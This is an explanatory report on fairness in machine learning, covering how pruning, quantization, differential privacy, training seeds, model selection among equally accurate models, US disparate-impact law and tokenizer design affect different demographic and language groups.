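A different kind of pruning gives stronger evidence that compression can harm one group more than others. In *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) removed half the individual weights from a large Whisper model. On Fair-Speech, WER rose by 7.9 points for Black speakers and only 0.4 for Asian speakers. Both the difference and the ratio between the two groups' error rates grew. If each error takes five seconds to fix, the difference in correction time grew from 30 to 64 seconds per minute of speech. Differences in background noise did not explain the gap between ethnic groups, which was larger after the researchers adjusted for noise.

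Ginjala and colleagues used a pruning method called Wanda, which removes the weights that seem to matter least on a set of sample recordings. They used 128 clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. Wanda may therefore have removed weights that matter mainly for other kinds of speech, though the researchers did not test other samples.

They also tried quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, and distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. Quantization had mixed effects. With one four-bit method, the smallest Whisper model produced runaway or endlessly repeating transcripts for 30% of recordings by speakers with a Kanuri accent, up from 5%, though that accent had only 66 recordings. Distillation narrowed the gap between groups in 21 of 27 comparisons.

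Other speech results are also mixed. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) cites work in which removing more than half the weights of a keyword detector sharply widened the gap between women and men, and other work in which pruning made speech features less biased. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compared systems that condense the audio by different amounts before a language model processes it. The system that condensed it least had a smaller gap between accents but a larger gap between ethnic groups than the system that condensed it most.

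### Where the idea came from

Concern that compression affects demographic groups differently goes back largely to *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), in which Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues pruned networks trained to identify blond hair in the CelebA dataset. Removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%. But the false positive rate, the share of people without blond hair whom the network classifies as blond, rose by 49.5% for men and 6.3% for women, relative to each group's rate before pruning.

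Those percentages exaggerate the contrast, because men's false positive rate was very low to begin with. It rose from 0.93% to about 1.4%, while women's rose from 4.1% to about 4.4%. The share of blond people the network missed also rose, and it rose more for women (from 19% to about 27%) than for men (from 63% to about 68%). In relative terms, total errors rose by almost the same amount for men and women, just under 25%. The results for age support the paper's claim better. Total errors rose by 36% for older people and 21% for younger ones, and older people already had the higher error rate.

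### Gradients and curvature

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, offer a mathematical explanation of why the damage can be unequal. Let R(a) be the increase in group a's average loss when pruning changes the network's weights by an amount Δ. Then

R(a) ≤ ‖gₐ‖ × ‖Δ‖ + ½ × λ(Hₐ) × ‖Δ‖² + terms of order ‖Δ‖³

Here ‖gₐ‖ is the length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the group's loss changes as the weights move. The largest curvature of that loss, λ(Hₐ), measures how fast the slope changes. The size of the weight change, ‖Δ‖, is the same for every group, so any difference in the bound between groups comes from their slopes and curvatures.

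Small groups tend to have larger loss gradients at the end of training. Training ideally ends where the gradient of the average loss is zero. If group A makes up 90% of the data and group B 10%, then 0.9 × g_A + 0.1 × g_B = 0, where g_A and g_B are the gradients of each group's average loss. B's gradient is therefore nine times as long as A's and points the other way. The trained network is almost at the best point for A but some way from the best point for B.

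Curvature tends to be high for people the network is unsure about. For a yes-or-no classifier that gives a probability p, part of the bound on curvature is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A small change in the weights can flip an uncertain decision but not a confident one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that pruning moves the weights by 0.5. Group A has a gradient of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, and group B has a gradient of 0.9 and a curvature of 6. Ignoring the smallest terms, A's loss can rise by at most 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30, and B's by at most 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.20.

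Tran and colleagues found the expected pattern in a network that classified faces by ethnicity. The network had high accuracy on White people, who made up 42% of the data, and pruning barely affected it. Pruning reduced accuracy much more for a category labelled "Others", which made up 7% of the data and had larger gradients.

However, the formula gives only an upper limit, so a group with a higher limit need not suffer more. It is also most accurate for small changes in the weights, and deleting eight layers and retraining the projector is a large change. Kolluri and colleagues did not measure gradients or curvature, so nobody knows whether these explain their results. The results do fit one prediction of the theory. Because a group's gradient tends to be larger when the network makes more errors on it, pruning should add the most errors for the groups that already had the most.

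### The unequal cost of privacy

Large gradients also put small groups at a disadvantage in differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. The usual method computes a gradient for each training example, clips it to a maximum length, adds random noise to the sum and then updates the weights. Clipping limits any one person's influence, and the noise hides what remains.

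Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed the effect with handwritten digits. They cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits alone. A model trained in the ordinary way recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. A model trained with differential privacy recognised 77% of 8s and 98% of 2s.

Early in ordinary training, the average gradient was about 12 for the 8s and below 3 for the common digits. Clipping at 1 shrinks a gradient of 3 to a third of its length and one of 12 to a twelfth, so the examples the model still has the most to learn from lose the most influence. A batch of 256 images also contained only two or three 8s, too few to stand out against the noise. Accuracy on 8s was 93% with either clipping or noise alone and fell sharply only when the two were combined.

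In pruning, a steep slope means that a group's loss is sensitive to changes in a finished network, whereas the clipping and noise in private training keep the network from reducing that group's loss as it learns. The same paper found unequal losses for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English.

Later work has made the effect look less inevitable. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, found that private training significantly widened the accuracy gap on four of six datasets. Choosing settings specifically for private training narrowed the gap on three datasets but removed the extra disparity on only one. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) reports that private models pretrained on public images have gaps similar to those of ordinary models. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential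 Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, warn that public pretraining helps less when the public and private data have different features.

### Language models and stable averages

Compression can change a language model's treatment of two groups in opposite directions, leaving its overall bias score unchanged. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) applied 11 compression methods to three models with eight or nine billion weights. One of their tests, WinoBias, measures how often a model prefers an answer that fits a gender stereotype about occupations.

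A three-bit quantization method raised one model's preference for stereotyped answers by about 6 points on items about men and lowered it by about 4 on items about women, while the overall score hardly changed. Removing 15% of the layers shifted the two scores by about +7 and −9 points. Some changes for single occupations were much larger. In one pruned model, the score for "secretary" fell by 53 points while the overall score fell by 2. The 95% confidence interval for that 53-point fall runs from 14 to 78 points, so its size is very uncertain. A few extreme results are also likely by chance when many occupations and compression methods are tested.

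The same study gives some reason to doubt that compression mainly destroys what is rare. On one set of factual questions, compressed models kept a larger share of their original accuracy on obscure facts than on famous ones, although they still answered more questions about famous facts correctly. A second set showed no consistent order.

### Choosing a compressed model for release

The simplest remedy, as Kolluri and colleagues recommend, is to test the compressed model on every group and release it only if the error rate for the worst-served group is low enough. They treated a system as usable if its overall WER was at most 40%, and all five versions of the large model met that limit. Applying the limit to every group would rule out the versions with six and eight layers removed, because both had a WER above 40% for Black speakers.

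A limit of 40% would still allow the first cut. A company could also refuse any version that performs significantly worse for any group than the uncompressed model. A limit only on the gap between groups would reward making the model worse for the groups it serves best. Either rule needs enough recordings from each group to detect a change of about one point, and Kolluri and colleagues had 7,799 from Black speakers but only 749 from Middle Eastern and North African speakers.

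When a company has no group labels, Hooker and colleagues suggest looking for examples on which compressed and uncompressed models disagree. They trained 30 networks of each kind and picked out the photographs for which the most common predicted label differed between the two kinds. Even the uncompressed networks classified only about half of these photographs correctly, and people with rare attributes were over-represented among them. A human reviewer can then inspect a few thousand pictures instead of a whole dataset.

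Testing matters partly because methods differ so much in their effects. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) compared ways of discarding parts of an image before they reach a model that matches images with text. Most standard methods reduced worst-group accuracy by no more than 7% in relative terms, but one reduced it by 37%.

Engineers can also take groups into account when they decide what to prune. Suppose removing one weight would do 4 units of damage to one group and none to three others, while removing a second would do 1 unit to each. The average damage is 1 in both cases, so a method based only on averages would rate the two weights equally. Zhang (2026), in *When Compression Scores Cannot Decide*, uses this example but also shows that better scores are not enough. One score predicted a 16% improvement for the worst group, but the models it selected were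 6% to 8% worse than two alternatives. Measuring complete pruned models on each group and choosing the best gave gains of 3% to 8%. The groups were types of text, such as general writing and rare programming code, so the gains may not carry over to groups of people.

Tran and colleagues instead retrain the network while requiring every group's loss to equal the overall loss. On one face dataset with half the weights removed, retraining this way both before and after pruning narrowed the accuracy gap between age groups from 18.6 to 14.4 points and lowered overall accuracy only from 54.5% to 54.1%. With 90% removed, retraining after pruning narrowed the gap from 13.4 to 5 points, but accuracy fell from 55.9% to 47.2%, which looks like levelling down.

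Some researchers use pruning itself to reduce bias in language models. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) compares pairs of prompts that differ only in a demographic detail, finds the neurons that react most to the difference, and sets some of them to zero. *Less Is More?* (2025), which studies summaries of people's opinions, removes weights that are seldom active but strongly influence the output. Both methods are meant to reduce bias in text. They may not suit a speech recogniser that makes errors transcribing Black speakers, because making it less sensitive to differences between speakers could remove information it needs to transcribe their speech.

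## The same speech system trained six times: chance and the choice among equally accurate models

Kolluri and colleagues trained each pruned version of their speech system only once, so chance may account for part of the changes they measured. Training always involves some randomness, such as the order of the recordings. A number called the training seed fixes these random elements, and a different seed gives a slightly different model. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) measured how much the gaps between groups of speakers change when only the seed changes.

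Their system, Granite-Speech-2B, also has a speech encoder, a projector and a language model. They compared the effect of the seed with that of a design choice, the compression factor, which is the number of encoder time steps the projector condenses into one unit for the language model. They tried factors of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8, which turned ten seconds of speech into 168 units at the lowest factor and 63 at the highest. In their earlier comparison, compression had seemed to matter for fairness, but those systems also differed in encoder, language model and training data. This time they kept everything else the same.

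Every run started from the publicly released model and adjusted its projector and LoRA matrices on 460 hours of audiobook readings. Five of the 14 runs covered the compression factors with one seed. The other nine added more seeds, bringing the total to six at the standard factor of 5 and three each at factors 3 and 8.

### Six models that look the same in testing

On new audiobook recordings, the six runs at the standard setting had word error rates (WERs) within 0.04 points of each other. On Common Voice, their WERs differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run with the best audiobook result did worst. On Fair-Speech, the WER for Black speakers, the worst-served group, varied by 4.68 points between seeds. Researchers usually show uncertainty by resampling the test recordings of a single run, which here gives a 95% interval only 1.76 points wide.

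To compare the effects of seed and compression fairly, Ginjala and colleagues used the nine runs that paired each of three seeds with each of three compression factors. They calculated how much of the variation in the normalised gap (the highest group WER minus the lowest, divided by the overall WER) each one explained.

| Gap between | Explained by seed | Explained by compression |
|---|---|---|
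| Ethnic groups (Fair-Speech) | 85.3% | 8.3% |
| Accents (Common Voice) | 91.0% | 1.1% |
| Men and women (Fair-Speech) | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| Age groups (Fair-Speech) | 4.9% | 90.8% |

The seed mattered far more than compression for ethnicity and accent, and far less for gender and age. But Ginjala and colleagues had decided in advance to use the ethnicity gap as their main measure only if seeds moved it at least 1.5 times as much as compression did, so the headline result was bound to show a large seed effect. When they used the ratio of the highest to the lowest WER instead, the seed's share for ethnicity fell to 53.2% and compression's rose to 40.6%. The seed caused more variation than compression in 23 of 30 combinations of groups and measures, which is probably a more representative result.

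Adding 500 hours of more varied recordings reduced that count to 6 of 30. This changed both the amount and the variety of the data, so it is unclear which mattered more. Amount alone is unlikely to explain the reduction, because going from 100 to 460 hours of similar recordings had made the seed effect larger. Training for three passes through the data instead of one didn't help either.

### Underspecification and the order of the data

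D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process like this underspecified because it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the kind it was trained on. The hair-colour classifier had a different problem. Using gender as a shortcut to hair colour improved its accuracy on the training data, so retraining would tend to reproduce the same fault. When a process is underspecified, models with and without the fault do equally well on such data, and something arbitrary determines which one training produces.

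D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT from scratch five times and then adapted each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models were similarly accurate, scoring between 0.87 and 0.90. But they differed a lot in how closely they linked occupations to gender, for instance by rating "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". The correlation between these associations and women's share of each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, and the more accurate models were hardly more stereotyped.

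They also trained ten copies of a model that identifies skin conditions, which differed only in some of their random starting weights. The copies' accuracy varied more on certain skin types than overall. For one type, with 798 test pictures, the extra variation was more than sampling noise would usually produce (p = 0.03), though they treat this result as exploratory.

The random order of the training data can affect the gap between groups more than the random starting weights do. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small network on census records to predict who earns more than $50,000, and tracked the gap in error rates between men and women during training. When they kept the data order fixed and varied the starting weights across 50 runs, the gap rose and fell almost in step from run to run, with an average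 correlation of 0.94. In another 50 runs they fixed the starting weights and varied the order, and the correlation was 0.04.

This seems to happen because a network's predictions for a small group depend heavily on the last examples it was trained on. The smallest group in the census data was women with high incomes. Even after overall accuracy had settled, the share of these women whose prediction changed at least once was nearly twice that of any other group. When Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 networks with different training histories and trained them all on the same final batches of data, the gaps between groups became similar across the networks.

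The choice of which batches come last in training can be used to change the gap deliberately. Ending with batches that balanced high and low earners among women narrowed the gap about as well as standard remedies did. Ending with unbalanced batches widened it with little loss of overall accuracy, so someone could make a model less fair without altering the dataset.

Data order is also the most likely cause of the variation between seeds in the speech study. All its runs began with the same weights, and 78% of the seed variation in the ethnicity gap remained when the researchers turned off dropout, the random disabling of parts of a network during training. They did not control every source of randomness in the hardware, so they do not attribute all of the remaining variation to data order.

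### How big a difference has to be

Suppose each run's normalised gap is the system's long-run average plus a random amount with standard deviation σ. The difference between two independent runs has variance σ² + σ² = 2σ², and therefore a standard deviation of √2 × σ. If the two systems have the same average gap, and the random amounts follow a bell curve, 95% of differences will be smaller than

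1.96 × √2 × σ ≈ 2.77σ

Ginjala and colleagues estimated σ at 0.108 for the ethnicity gap, so the gaps of two systems trained once each must differ by more than 0.30 before anyone can rule out the seed as the explanation. Averaging n runs of each system divides this threshold by √n, so four runs each would lower it to 0.15.

By this standard, many published differences are too small to distinguish from chance. In the pruning study, for example, the normalised gap never moved more than 0.08 from its starting value. A difference between two of the 355 face recognition runs is also weak evidence about their architectures, although a pattern across many runs is more reliable because seed effects partly cancel. Two designs may still differ in fairness when the measured difference is below the threshold, but one run of each isn't enough to show it. Someone who makes 20 comparisons should expect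 about one to pass the threshold by chance.

The figure of 0.30 is not a reliable threshold for other systems. It is based on a standard deviation estimated from only six runs, which is very imprecise. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the true threshold could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7. It also depends on the measure and the training data. Ginjala and colleagues calculate that detecting a difference of 0.5 in the ratio between ethnic groups' WERs would take five runs per system with 460 hours of training audio, but only one with 960. For accents, it would take 94 runs with 460 hours, which they describe as "more than anyone will train". Kolluri and colleagues trained their projectors from random weights, which adds a source of variation that the six-seed study excluded, so their threshold may well be higher.

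Training a model many times takes a lot of computing. Ganesh and colleagues found a substitute that needs only one run, which is to save the network after each pass through the data and measure the gap each time. On the census task, the spread across 200 passes of one run closely matched the spread across 200 separate runs. The method works only once accuracy has settled, so it can't be used for a speech system trained for a single pass.

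### Keeping the fairest of many models

A designer can also use this variation by training many models and keeping the fairest of those that are accurate enough. Model multiplicity is the existence of many equally accurate models for one task, and the Rashomon set is the set of all models whose accuracy is within some tolerance ε of the best. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) lists changing the seed as one way to find such models, along with changing design choices and resampling the training data.

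Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and half of each group would repay. One model wrongly refuses 20 creditworthy women and makes no other mistakes. A second wrongly refuses ten creditworthy men and ten creditworthy women. Both are 90% accurate, but the first approves 50 men and 30 women, while the second approves 40 of each. Switching from the first model to the second doesn't change the lender's accuracy, but ten creditworthy men lose their loans. If the total number of mistakes stays the same, a model can make fewer mistakes about one group only by making more about another.

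How much a gap between groups can shrink without a loss of accuracy depends on how accurate the model already is. In the lending example at the start of this report, 20% of group A and 40% of group B would default. A perfect model would refuse exactly those people, which leaves a gap of 20 percentage points in refusal rates. The most accurate way to equalize the rates is to refuse all 80 defaulters in A and half of the 80 in B, which gives an accuracy of 93.3%. Any model less accurate than that has, on paper, an equally accurate alternative with no gap in refusals. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) prove a general version of this in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*. The result weakens a company's claim that accuracy makes a gap unavoidable, but it doesn't show how to find the better model, since nobody knows in advance who will default.

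A company is unlikely to get the fairer model by chance. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model picked at random from the Rashomon set is much less fair than the fairest one in it. It also shows that the set grows very quickly with ε, so a company that can tolerate slightly more error has many more models to choose from. However, the paper's set includes every possible way of assigning yes and no to the people in the data, and ordinary training could never produce many of those. The results are therefore closer to an upper limit on what a company could gain than to a prediction of what it would gain.

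Laufer and colleagues tested a method that a company could use. They produced batches of 100 similar models by resampling the training data or changing the seed, picked the model with the smallest gap in selection rates on an evaluation set, and measured it on separate test data. For decision trees on Adult, a census dataset about income, the chosen model's gap was 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average of the 100 models. For random forests, which average many decision trees, choosing among models that differed only in their seed narrowed the gap by 0.6 points and slightly improved performance. For logistic regression, the gap shrank by 1.7 points and performance fell. On the much smaller German Credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, no method made a significant difference.

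### The luck of the winner

Separate test data matter because the model that looks fairest on the evaluation set owes part of its small gap to luck. Suppose 100 models have true gaps that average 10 points, and the evaluation set measures each gap with some random error. The lowest of 100 draws from a bell curve is typically about 2.5 standard deviations below the average. Part of the lowest measured gap's distance from the average is probably measurement error, so that model's true gap is probably larger than the measured one.

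| Standard deviation of true gaps | Standard deviation of measurement error | Measured gap of the winner | Its true gap, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 6.5 | 8.2 |

In the first row, all the models are equally unfair, but the search appears to halve the gap. In the second, the search appears to reduce the gap by 5.6 points, but the true reduction is 1.1. The fraction of the apparent reduction that is real is s² / (s² + v²), where s is the standard deviation of the true gaps and v is that of the measurement error. The third row uses an evaluation set about four times as large, which halves the measurement error. The model selected there has a larger measured gap than the one selected in the second row, but a smaller true gap.

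Small groups make this worse because they have the fewest people in the evaluation set. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* reports that its corrected models did substantially worse on test data than in validation, probably because the validation set contained so few members of the minority groups. Similarly, among the 50 medical imaging models compared in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), those with high validation accuracy often did poorly in testing. Selection can still work when the groups are large enough, as it did for CelebA and for medical images when researchers chose models by their worst-group results.

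A researcher who tries many seeds and reports only the best is doing something like p-hacking, which is running analyses until one gives a significant result. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) calls this selective reporting of seeds "seed hacking". It also points out that in differentially private training, the seed determines the noise that protects people's records, so choosing it by a rule that an attacker could guess breaks the privacy guarantee.

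*The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) raises another concern. If two models are practically indistinguishable to the lender but only one would approve a particular applicant, that person's loan depends on an arbitrary choice. Picking the fairest model at least gives the lender a reason for its choice, but it doesn't do much to answer the objection of an applicant who may have been refused because of how the computer shuffled the data.

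### Less discriminatory alternatives in US law

American discrimination law already had a place for this idea. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be illegal because of its effects even if nobody meant to discriminate. A case has three steps:

1. The person suing shows that a practice, such as a credit model, disadvantages a protected group.
2. The company shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
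3. The person suing can still win by showing that an alternative would meet that need with less disparate impact.

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that model multiplicity should change the second step. A company can hardly call its model necessary if reasonable effort would have found an equally accurate and less discriminatory one. They would therefore require the company to show that it had searched. Its developers already train and compare many models, while a rejected applicant usually has neither the data nor the expertise to do so.

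The investigation of the lender Upstart shows how such a duty could lead to deadlock. The investigators counted an alternative model as equally good if its performance fell within the margin of uncertainty around the existing model's score, and they found several that qualified. Upstart replied that the recommended approach would "unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models" and declined to adopt it. The two sides never agreed on what counts as equal performance, which is the choice of ε in the definition of the Rashomon set.

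Once the outcomes are known, anybody can write a rule that looks perfect, such as one that approves exactly the people in the old records who repaid and every new applicant. Laufer and colleagues therefore argue that courts should judge an alternative model by how it could reasonably be expected to perform on new people. They also warn against punishing companies for rejecting a model that later proves fairer. In their random forest experiment with different seeds, the model that looked fairest on the evaluation data was the fairest on the test data only 30% of the time. On German Credit the figure was around 1%, the same as picking one of 100 models at random.

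Lenders have a further problem, because they learn whether someone repays only if they grant the loan. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, develop a statistical test for whether a less discriminatory alternative exists when outcomes are missing in this way. In some cases they can construct a model that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been. The work is still theoretical, and they are still working on the software and real applications.

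The federal government has been abandoning the disparate-impact doctrine. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026, in line with other agencies, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has also changed Regulation B, which implements the main federal law against credit discrimination, so that it no longer bans lending practices for their discriminatory effects alone. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and community development association sued on 29 October to overturn the change, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from an organisation representing them. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending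 Rules*.

Disparate impact is more secure in employment law because Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991, including the step about alternatives. An agency can't repeal that statute, though it can decline to enforce it. For credit, the legal pressure to search for a fairer model now depends largely on how the courts rule on the CFPB's change.

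## Tokenizers that cost some languages more than others

The loss and the training seed affect a model while it learns, but a tokenizer can put people who write in a particular language at a disadvantage before training starts. A tokenizer splits text into units called tokens, and the same message can take several times as many tokens in one language as in another. Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, so the message can cost more in some languages.

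### How merging favours the majority

Most language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts with very small units and builds larger ones:

1. Split the training text into its smallest units, such as letters.
2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring units occurs.
3. Merge the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs, and add that token to the vocabulary.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the vocabulary is full.

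The finished tokenizer splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order.

Suppose the training text has 100 words, 90 from language A and 10 from language B. In A, "den" occurs 50 times and "dem" 40 times. In B, "yok" occurs 6 times and "yol" 4 times. The vocabulary has room for three merges.

| Merge | Occurrences | Tokens for the 90 words of A | Tokens for the 10 words of B |
|---|---|---|---|
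| None yet | | 270 | 30 |
| d + e | 90 | 180 | 30 |
| de + n | 50 | 130 | 30 |
| de + m | 40 | 90 | 30 |

A word now takes one token in A and three in B. The pair y + o, with ten occurrences, would have come fourth, but the vocabulary is full. A real majority language has thousands of words, so many more of its pairs would come before those of the minority language.

Each merge removes one token for every occurrence of the pair, so merging the most frequent pair reduces the total number of tokens the most. BPE therefore selects merges for overall compression. This is an average that language B barely affects, just as the blond men barely affected the hair-colour classifier's average loss.

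Most tokenizers now start from bytes instead of letters, which puts some languages at a second disadvantage. UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter, two for a Greek, Cyrillic or Arabic letter, and three for a Chinese character or a Burmese letter. If B used a three-byte script, each of its words would start as nine units and still be nine units long after the three merges in the table.

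### The first measurements

In *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (2023), Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues counted tokens in FLORES-200, a set of 2,000 Wikipedia sentences that human translators put into 200 languages. For each language they calculated a premium, the number of tokens divided by the number for the same text in English. With the tokenizer of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the lowest premium for any language other than English was about 1.5, for Portuguese. The premium was 3.0 for Arabic, 11.7 for Burmese and 15 for Shan, a language of Myanmar. One Shan word for "you", written with a consonant and three other marks, took nine tokens, while the English word took one.

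A high premium raises the price in proportion. It also slows the model down, though less than proportionally. RoBERTa, an older model, took almost twice as long to process Shan as English. A model can also take in only a limited number of tokens at once, and Petrov and colleagues calculated that less than a tenth as much Burmese as English would fit. Charging by the character would still leave prices unequal, since Shan uses about 4.6 times as many characters as Cantonese for the same text.

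*Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found that using ChatGPT to summarise news in Telugu or Amharic cost up to four times as much as in English. ChatGPT could then handle only 4,096 tokens at a time, and most of the Telugu and Amharic test articles used so many that not even one worked example would fit in the prompt. Such examples improved ChatGPT's answers in most languages where they did fit, so Telugu and Amharic speakers probably got worse answers too. The languages with high costs and poor results also tended to be spoken by people who could least afford the service.

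### Tokenizers in 2026

OpenAI has since closed much of the gap for some languages. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) compares GPT-4's tokenizer with o200k, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o and whose vocabulary is twice as large. With the older tokenizer, Hindi needed 4.78 times as many tokens as English and Marathi 5.04 times. With o200k, those ratios fell to 1.57 and 1.82. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, compared translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found that the ratio for Amharic fell from about 10 with older tokenizers to 6.8 with o200k. The change therefore removed about 85% of the tokens Hindi needed beyond English, but only about a third of those for Amharic.

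*The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) measured the tokenizers of widely used 2026 models on professionally translated news. OpenAI's GPT-5 models still used the o200k tokenizer.

| Language | OpenAI o200k | Llama 3 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek | Gemma 3 | Mistral Tekken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.40 |
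| Hindi | 1.61 | 2.63 | 4.56 | 2.90 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
| Wolof | 1.62 | 1.78 | 1.79 | 1.75 | 1.64 | 1.73 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 8.50 | 6.27 | 6.46 | 2.43 | 14.32 |

Across 124 translations, the median premium ranged from 1.69 to 2.15 depending on the tokenizer, so the typical language still needs roughly twice as many tokens as English. For the worst-affected languages, the premium depends heavily on which company's model someone uses. Khmer's premium is almost six times as high with Mistral's tokenizer as with Google's Gemma 3.

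The number of speakers explains little of the difference between languages. Wolof has far fewer speakers than Hindi, but it needs fewer tokens with four of the six tokenizers, probably because it uses the Latin alphabet. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds the same pattern more widely, with low premiums for small languages in Latin script and steep ones for those in other scripts. The premium for Tamasheq, a Berber language, drops sharply when the language is written in Latin letters instead of its own script.

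In the same study, the tokenizer of multilingual BERT, an older model, uses less than half as many tokens for Shan as for English. The count is probably low because the tokenizer replaces each Shan word it cannot represent with a single "unknown" token, which loses the text. Câmara found that a tokenizer built for Portuguese did this to as much as half the text in non-Latin scripts, and excluded those results.

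Premiums also don't show which model is cheapest. The tokenizer of Anthropic's recent Claude models had an ordinary premium of 1.45 for French, but it split the English news into 84,000 tokens, while the other tokenizers produced 52,000 to 54,000. Buyers can find the cheapest model by comparing the price of a whole document.

In long conversations, the extra cost can exceed the premium. Serval simulated an AI agent that re-sends the whole conversation at every turn, using Google's prices, which double once the input passes 200,000 tokens. With a premium of 1.41, the French version reaches the higher price at turn 29 and the English version at turn 41. Between those turns, each French turn costs 2.8 times as much as the English one. Larger context windows have made the problem Ahia and colleagues found with worked examples less pressing, but a window still holds less content in some languages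 than in others. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found a premium of 1.56 for Bengali explanations of programming errors with the o200k tokenizer, so a window of 128,000 tokens holds as much in Bengali as 82,000 tokens would in English.

### Bigger vocabularies and more balanced text

A bigger vocabulary leaves room for small languages after the tokenizer has merged the majority language's common pairs. It also requires more parameters, because the model stores a list of numbers for every token. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) gives the example of Gemma-2-2B, which uses 22.6% of its parameters for a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

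Designers can also change the mix of text used to train the tokenizer. Serval trained tokenizers on French and English, keeping the vocabulary at 50,000 tokens and varying only the share of French. Raising that share from 0% to 25% cut the French premium from about 1.8 to 1.17. Going from 25% to 75% reduced the French token count by only another 2.3% and raised the English count by 3.8%. The first merges in a language cover its most common words and account for most of the reduction in tokens. For the same reason, Petrov and colleagues estimated that English would need only 10% more tokens with a third of GPT-4's vocabulary, which would leave the rest for other languages.

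A tokenizer designed for one language can need more tokens for others. Compared with Mistral's tokenizer, which is the same size, Serval's French tokenizer used 11.5% fewer tokens for French but about 30% more for Spanish and 38% more for German.

In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 tokenizers, each for one of 97 languages. Even when the tokenizers had the same vocabulary size and were trained on the same amount of text, the number of tokens they needed for the same sentences varied widely between languages. The variation was about as large with the biggest vocabulary as with the smallest.

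Some languages need more tokens than others partly because of pre-tokenization, a step that cuts text into chunks, usually at spaces, before any merging. Merges cannot cross the cuts, so a language that uses many short words ends up with more tokens. When Arnett and colleagues allowed merges across spaces, token counts fell and became more equal across languages. Giving each language its own vocabulary size also made the counts more equal.

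### Parity-aware byte-pair encoding

Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, changed the objective itself. If CR is the amount of text that fits into one token on average, ordinary BPE looks for the list of merges m that makes CR as large as possible for the whole training text. The parity-aware version looks for

maximise over m: min over languages ℓ of CR(ℓ; m)

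Like group DRO, the algorithm tries to improve the result for the worst-off group, which here is the language whose text is compressed least. At each step it finds that language and merges the most frequent pair of adjacent tokens in its text. It measures compression on a small set of sentences translated into every language, so that the comparison is fair.

In the invented example, both languages start at three tokens per word. Suppose ties go to A. The algorithm merges d + e in A, then y + o in B, which brings both languages to two tokens per word. The last merge goes to A and produces "den". B now needs 2 tokens per word and A an average of 1.44, so B's premium has dropped from 3 to about 1.4. But the whole text takes 150 tokens instead of 120.

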